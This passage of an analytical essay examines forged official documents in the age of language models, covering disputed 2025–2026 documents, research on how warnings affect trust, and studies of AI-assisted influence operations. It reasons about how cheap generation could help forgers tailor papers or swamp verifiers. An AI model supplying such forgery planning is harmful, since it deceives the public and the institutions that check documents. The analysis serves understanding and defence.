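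### Denials in 2025

Neither of two well-known disputes in 2025 over written documents involved a proven false claim of forgery. In one, *The Atlantic* reported in March that its editor had been added by mistake to a group on the messaging app Signal in which senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. The White House press secretary called the story a hoax, but a spokesman for the National Security Council had already said that the messages appeared to be authentic. Officials disputed whether the messages amounted to war plans, not whether they were authentic.

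In July *The Wall Street Journal* described a letter bearing Donald Trump's name in an album for Jeffrey Epstein's fiftieth birthday. Trump called it fake and sued. In September a congressional committee released a copy it had obtained from Epstein's estate. This showed that the newspaper had not invented the letter, but it did not establish who wrote it. The White House continued to deny that Trump had written or signed it. A document found in someone's files can still be a forgery, as was the false letter from Epstein to Larry Nassar.

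Trump gave a clearer example of the tactic that same September, when he said that a video of somebody throwing a bag from a White House window was probably made with AI, although his staff had indicated to reporters that it was real. He added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The evidence is stronger in an older case involving a written document, because a digital signature on one of the stolen Podesta emails contradicted the suggestion that somebody had doctored it.

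### A CIA paper that nobody forged

On 16 July 2026 Trump gave a televised address on foreign interference in American elections and quoted a three-page CIA note, "Sensitive PRC Reporting from 2018–2020". According to PBS, the note says that in mid-2018 the Chinese Communist Party wanted to use Trump's opponents to take votes away from him and make him resign or lose the next election. Trump accused intelligence officers of covering up such information.

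The White House published the note, so it is not a forgery. The dispute is over who wrote it, when and why. In *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*, Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026) point out that officials had blacked out its author and date, and that it contains no analytic judgements. It summarises raw intelligence, which analysts have not necessarily checked or put in context. Bower and colleagues think it most likely that senior CIA officials or the White House ordered the note and that somebody outside the agency's analysis branch drafted it.

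The Steady State reached a similar conclusion in *Documents Released in Conjunction with President Trump’s Speech* (2026), its 28 July letter to Congress and two inspectors general. Democracy Docket's *Did the White House order up a CIA document* (2026) describes the group as a nonpartisan organisation of more than 400 former national security officials. The group's experts called the note "probably a cherry-picked compilation based on genuine CIA raw-reporting streams", most likely put together for the speech. They based this on the missing author, date, serial number and sourcing, and on signs that somebody had stamped and scanned the paper outside the usual process.

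They also offered an innocent explanation, that an office that doesn't normally write analysis had put the note together in a hurry. They said this would fit the same evidence and differ mainly in intent. They had seen only the copy on the White House website and called their assessment preliminary. The critics are also not all separate sources, because Julia Curlee, who co-wrote the earlier article, is the former CIA analyst quoted in Raw Story's *'Weird' China document flagged by ex-intel officials as 'tailor-made' to 'placate Trump'* (2026).

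Another note in the same release, a summary of old reports on Venezuela, is dated 29 June 2026 and lists the CIA's analysis branch as its author. Just Security notes that it is also described in its text as not being a comprehensive reassessment, and that it includes the limits of its sources. The CIA was evidently able to date this kind of summary, which makes the gaps look stranger.

The China note's date matters because Trump used the note as evidence of a cover-up. If officers wrote it in 2020, somebody may have kept it from him. If they wrote it in July 2026, nobody could have hidden it in 2020, though somebody might have hidden the reports it summarises.

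The government defended the release as a whole. A White House fact sheet (2026), approved by the heads of the CIA and three other bodies, says that intelligence agencies originally produced the documents and approved the factual statements taken from them for the speech. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026), issued the day after the speech, says that one analyst admitted "deliberately massaging" the president's daily briefing to keep election intelligence out. Neither statement explains why the note has no author or date. The fact sheet's account could be true even if the critics are right, because CIA officers could have produced the note at the White House's request.

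The note's content isn't absurd either, since PBS reports that US officials also assessed in August 2020 that China preferred Trump to lose. But Bower and colleagues cite a July 2020 publication in which the CIA judged that China did not then intend to interfere covertly to sway the result. The three-page note does not include that judgment.

A digital signature would only confirm that the CIA issued the note, so it would not help with any of this. The unredacted date and the underlying reports would help much more. Critics who called the note a fake would themselves be making a false claim of forgery, which the government could easily refute without answering the better questions.

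### Do warnings damage trust in true information?

Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt true information. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think real ones were fake. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

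Some loss of belief in true information may be worth accepting if people become better at telling it from false information. Andrew Guess and colleagues found in 2020 that a short set of tips for spotting false news improved this ability in the United States and among educated internet users in India. Belief in false headlines fell by more than belief in mainstream ones.

The kind of warning seems to matter. In a 2020 experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading stories on social media reduced belief in true headlines, while labels on particular false headlines reduced belief in those headlines without affecting belief in the true ones. These studies used headlines, statements and videos, so the effects could differ for official documents.

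In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the press got the story right.

A general warning changes the reader's prior odds, much as the 80 forgeries did. If half of all leaked papers are forged, telling readers so will help them judge the papers better. But if only one in ten is forged, a warning that forgeries are everywhere could lead a reader to give a paper even odds of being genuine when the true figure is 90 per cent. A specific warning avoids this, because if the Ministry of Defence identifies a forged recall letter by its reference number, veterans can throw away that letter alone. After a general warning about fake letters, some may also throw away the genuine ones that the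 heads of the armed forces sent in November 2026.

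## How much cheap generation changes the risk

Extra forgeries can deceive people, or make them doubt genuine papers, only if somebody sees them. A hundred times as many forged documents therefore need not do a hundred times as much harm. A simple formula shows what else has to happen:

harm = number of forgeries × chance of breakout × chance of belief × consequence

A forgery breaks out when it spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. The chance of belief is the probability that, once it has broken out, the readers who matter accept it. The consequence is the damage it does if they accept it, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as money or votes.

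### One success becomes two

Suppose a group makes 10 forgeries a year by hand, and each has a 10 per cent chance of breakout, so one breaks out on average. With a language model the group makes 1,000, but it posts them from new accounts with no followers and they compete for the same readers, so each one's chance falls to 0.2 per cent. Two now break out on average, so a hundredfold rise in output has only doubled the number of successes. If each forgery succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one breakout in the year rises from 65 to 86 per cent.

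The table varies this example, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Forgeries | Chance of breakout | Chance of belief | Consequence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten papers made by hand | 10 | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Output rises, breakout falls to 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout falls only to 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 100 | 500 |
| Breakout falls to 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 50% | 100 | 25 |
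| Output rises and readers grow warier | 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| Ten papers, better made | 10 | 12% | 70% | 100 | 84 |
| One paper written for one office | 1 | 90% | 40% | 1,000 | 360 |

In the last row nothing has to go viral, and "breakout" means only that the paper reaches the right desk.

For a mass audience, the result depends mostly on how fast each paper's chance of breakout falls as output rises. If it fell to 0.1 per cent, the extra 990 papers would add nothing. Below that, the group would do less harm than before, but a sensible forger would notice and go back to making ten good ones. Harm would stay lower only if other people's forgeries used up readers' attention or made them warier.

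Multiplying averages can also understate the harm. Suppose half of the 1,000 papers each have a 0.4 per cent chance of breakout and would do 200 units of damage, while the other half have no chance of breakout and would do no damage. The averages are still 0.2 per cent and 100 units, but the total expected harm is 400 units instead of 200, because the papers that spread are also the damaging ones.

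### What lower cost can change

Forgers can use the savings from language models to make more attempts. People who could not previously have written or paid for a forgery can also try one. These newcomers may add more harm than extra forgeries from an experienced forger, because a man with a grudge against his local council isn't competing for the same readers as a foreign intelligence service. Other forgers may make the same number of forgeries but spend the savings on improving them, which should make each one more likely to break out and be believed.

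A large, consistent set of forged papers counts as one attempt in the formula, because the papers are likely to be believed or rejected together. A set may be more believable than a single memo, since reporters who compare the papers will find that they agree, and it gives newspapers more to write about. AI generation offers the largest savings on sets like this, but nobody appears to have documented a large AI-made set of forged state papers.

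Finally, a forger can tailor a document to one reader. In August 2025, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* described leaked documents that appeared to show that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and AI personas that adapted their messages to different audiences. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. A profile would help a forger choose a subject and a tone, but the forger would still need private details, such as General Haig's use of "Dear Joe".

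### Two forecasts from 2023

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues made the best early case for worry in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a collaboration between OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown that drew on a workshop with 30 experts. They expected language models to increase the number of propagandists, let each of them produce more, and improve the writing of those who didn't know their target's language or culture.

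They supported this with a rule for when a model saves money. Suppose a person can write *w* posts an hour or review *r* of them, and a share *u* of the model's drafts is usable. If computing costs almost nothing, the model is cheaper when

*r* / *w* > 1 / *u*

If only one draft in five is usable, a model still saves time as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. The same rule applies to documents. If a memo takes 12 hours to write and three to check, a model saves time when more than a quarter of its drafts are usable, which current models easily achieve.

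They also thought models would spare propagandists some risky shortcuts. Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. An editor who had received one of their articles noticed and started asking questions. Operatives linked to the Internet Research Agency instead hired real freelance journalists, who became suspicious and looked into their employer. With a model, propagandists can produce original articles in seconds without hiring writers who might investigate them.

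Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. In their view, people's appetite for misinformation limits how much they consume. Anyone who wants it can already find more than they could read, so more false stories don't bring in new readers or give existing ones more time to read. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and most of it reaches a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions.

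They were equally doubtful that better quality would matter much. Photoshop had been able to produce convincing fakes for decades, but most forgers did not bother because a real photograph with a false caption worked well enough. In their view, reaching people was harder than making the fakes. They wrote that because people see so much more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance. They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects elsewhere could be worse.

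In terms of the formula, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues mainly expected the number of forgeries and the chance of belief to rise. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought the chance of breakout would stay low enough to cancel most of that increase, and both groups could be right.

### More articles, much the same effect

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, they had a language model rewrite the copied articles. One of the first rewritten articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated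 it.

After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues made the more cautious comparison, with the busier period before the drop. They also report that the site covered a broader range of subjects, with their measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost double, but it is an increase of about 55 per cent. The measure reflects how many topics a typical article mixes, so it is weaker evidence that the whole site became more varied. The operators did start taking articles from a wider range of sources.

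The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the operators had increased their output without any measurable loss of quality. The study covers one site with no comparison group, and the operators may have changed their staff or budget at the same time.

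Wack and colleagues think that most of the extra articles served to make the site look like a working newspaper, so they should not be counted as extra attempts to deceive. The operation's main purpose was to launder more than a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated one about Volodymyr Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

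Cheap text may have raised the chance of breakout more than the number of forgeries. Soviet forgers needed real newspapers, but a model can fill an imitation newspaper every day for very little money, and the operators can replace it when somebody exposes it. Within months of the BBC's report on DC Weekly in December 2023, *The New York Times* had found several similar sites. But Wack and colleagues had no data on visitors, so they could not show that the yacht story spread further because the site looked busier.

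### How much more persuasive can a forgery get?

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the experiment reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They compared six articles from real Russian or Iranian campaigns with articles on the same subjects written by GPT-3, a weak model by today's standards. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim.

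| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each subject, after the same improvement | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive the model is. The researchers seem to have chosen the best articles by how many people they persuaded, so some of them probably did well by luck, and a propagandist would have to run a similar survey to find them. The experiment also measured agreement immediately after participants read one article, and none of the articles was presented as an official document.

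Newer models write much better than GPT-3, but readers can still resist what they write. *Don't panic yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, vaccines and climate policy. The models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Researchers also paid the participants, whereas a propagandist has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot.

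If 47 per cent of readers already agree with handmade propaganda, a perfect text could at most roughly double that share. But the number of forgeries can rise a hundredfold, and the number of people who see them can vary by far more.

### Who posts it

In February 2026 OpenAI gave an example of this variation from a Russian-linked network it called "Fish Food". One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers.

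All the tweets came from the same prompt, so AI use can't explain the difference in views. The larger account had about 730 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. Follower count probably explains most of that gap, and wording, timing or luck the rest. OpenAI concluded that AI use had probably not been decisive in any of its case studies. OpenAI sells the models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the view counts. A forged document might depend less than a tweet on who posts it first, because a reporter may pick it up for what it appears to prove.

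The same report covers the Chinese operators whose 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms drew so little response. This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the posts OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models, and OpenAI could not confirm how much the operators used Chinese models. They were also ordinary posts, not forged documents.

AI had not removed the need for staff either. The Chinese status reports described 300 operators in one province alone, together with several AI models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that in 2016, before language models, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week for American readers and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. The Chinese operators may have done much more work per person,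 but the agency evidently did not need AI to reach a large audience.

Two smaller operations in OpenAI's report did better by getting news outlets to publish their articles. In one, someone in Russia planted articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible sign that he existed. Three of the operation's Facebook pages had almost no followers, but established newspapers published articles under his name. OpenAI rated this operation 4 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity confined to one platform) to 6.

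### The forecasts after three years

Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and found that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. They also cite a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much advertising barely changes votes, a few extra forgeries in a crowded campaign are unlikely to change many.

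A forged document works somewhat differently from an advertisement because it has two apparent sources, the account that posts it and the institution named at the top. AI does little to make the account more trustworthy. Simon and Altay argue that AI can hardly do this for any source, and that a blurred video from the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an unknown account. They point out that people accepted at once that Elizabeth II had died because they trusted those who told them. But the authority a forgery borrows from the institution can sway even readers who are generally hard to persuade.

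Later campaigns give each side some support. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about data centres and tariffs. Some also asked for code to automate logins and manage several platforms at once, which should have made distribution easier. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category. OpenAI was in an awkward position, though, because it was assessing a network that was also spreading false claims about ChatGPT.

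A much more successful case came in October, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI called "Dark Clark". OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, and that in May they had used an email address falsely presented as a regional education directorate's.

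Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that this operation's operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. OpenAI could see its own users' requests, as with the bar card in "False Witness". The use of ChatGPT does not show that the forgeries caused the high rating, or that handmade ones would have done worse. Bot Mutiny adds that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it.

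The operation also contradicted one of the predictions from 2023. Its front, the Social Research Center, recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be the recruits' own original research. The operators hired people even though they had a model that could write such papers in minutes. Perhaps they wanted things a model doesn't have, such as local contacts and a name that an editor can look up. They were evidently prepared to take the risk, described in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, that an employee would become curious.

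Using a commercial chatbot also gives operators a new way to get caught, because their requests leave a record with the provider. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operation and much of this one from requests to polish progress reports. A group that ran an open-weight model privately would leave no such record, so the known cases may overrepresent careless groups.

The more alarming forecasts now concern AI agents that run an entire campaign, including the accounts. NATO StratCom COE describes one such campaign that supposedly reached over 85,000 people in seven days and led 347 genuine users to repeat its claims about heart medicine. The centre doesn't explain how it measured these figures or knew that the 347 users were genuine, so they can't count as evidence from the field. Such campaigns are still plausible. If agents learned to build a real following as cheaply as they now write text,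 the argument that distribution is the expensive part would be much weaker.

So far, the operators who succeeded have been those who found someone to spread their stories, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues were right that propagandists would adopt the models and produce more. They also listed reaching the target as one of the main limits on any campaign, so the two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest.

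### One reader or one hour

The argument about scarce attention applies to people who can choose what to look at. But a court clerk, a bank's compliance officer or a platform's lawyer has to read what arrives, so a forged order sent to one of them doesn't need to attract an audience, which Secondary Infektion never managed to do.

The 2023 report describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some subjects the legislators answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often than the students', and on others the response rates showed no detectable difference. The experiment shows that an office can spend time on AI-written mail without noticing, though these emails were letters of opinion and did not falsely claim to come from an official source.

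For an institution, the harm can grow faster than the number of forgeries. Forgeries aimed at the public compete with one another for attention, but those sent to an institution use up the attention of the people who are supposed to catch them. Suppose an office can verify 20 orders a day and obeys the rest. If it receives 15 genuine orders and five forged ones, it checks them all and catches every forgery. If the number of forgeries rises to 185, it can check only one order in ten, and on average it obeys about 166 forgeries a day. It could refuse every order it hasn't checked, but that would delay most of the genuine ones, including some that protect a child or freeze a thief's account.

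A forger who wants only one document gains little from lower costs, but may gain more from using a model to tailor it. Models can quickly read years of an agency's published orders and copy the format of the most suitable one. They also let one forger keep up conversations with many targets at once.

A forged document can also cause harm before anyone has time to check it. In August 2000 a former employee of a press release service used his knowledge of its procedures to send out a forged announcement in the name of Emulex, an American technology company. It said that the chief executive had resigned and that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. News services repeated it, and the shares lost more than half their value within minutes. The stock exchange halted trading and the price recovered the same day, but people who had sold in the panic had already lost money. The forger,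 who had bet that the shares would fall, made about $240,000.

He did this without AI, and better prose would hardly have helped him. He succeeded because he knew how to get the release onto a service that newsrooms trusted. In other emergencies, though, a model's speed could make a difference. If the authorities publish their own instructions six hours after an explosion, a forged evacuation order that takes an hour to make could circulate for five hours before they appear. One that takes twelve hours would come too late.

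Simon and Altay recognise that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information is available, but they see no reason it would have more effect than authentic material. At the start of a crisis, there may be no authentic material yet. Nobody seems to have measured how often forgers exploit these gaps.

### What nobody has counted

There is no reliable count of forged official documents over time, whether made with AI or not. Fact-checkers record the forgeries people ask them about, and AI companies record those their investigators notice their own customers making. Both miss forgeries sent quietly to a single office, and neither knows how many attempts failed. The formula's first two factors are therefore unknown, even for one country in one year.

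A rising count would also be hard to interpret. If forgers made 100 papers every year and investigators went from finding 20 to finding 40, the number of known forgeries would double while the real number stayed the same. The image watermarks that OpenAI added in 2026 could raise the number of known AI forgeries in the same way.

Two independent lists of known forgeries would allow a rough estimate of the total, using much the same method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose one organisation finds 60 forgeries in a year, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second organisation found 12 of the first one's 60, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all forgeries, its 40 are a fifth of the total, which is 200. This estimate would probably be too low, because both organisations would tend to notice the forgeries that spread widely.

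Courts, banks and platforms could keep better records, because they handle each document individually. Kodex's count of emergency requests that failed a second check would be much more useful if it were published every year as a share of all emergency requests. The records would need to separate proven forgeries from unanswered checks. They would also need to include whether there was evidence of AI use, what the recipient did, and how long it took to discover the forgery.

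Belief and consequences are no easier to measure. A view shows only that a post appeared on a screen, and people often share things they don't believe. One study of American Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts found no substantial effect on their political attitudes in late 2017. But some lies last for decades, such as the claim, spread by the Soviet Union in the 1980s, that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. A study published in 2005 found that 27 per cent of African Americans still believed it. That figure can't be attributed entirely to the Soviet campaign, because American doctors had given Black people other reasons to distrust them.

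The most useful experiment still missing would compare forgeries made with and without AI that have the same subject, supposed issuer and route to the reader. Researchers can't ethically release forged court orders to the public, but they could send them to staff at banks and platforms that had agreed to an unannounced test, as companies already do with fake phishing emails. The test could also show how many genuine orders staff wrongly refused.
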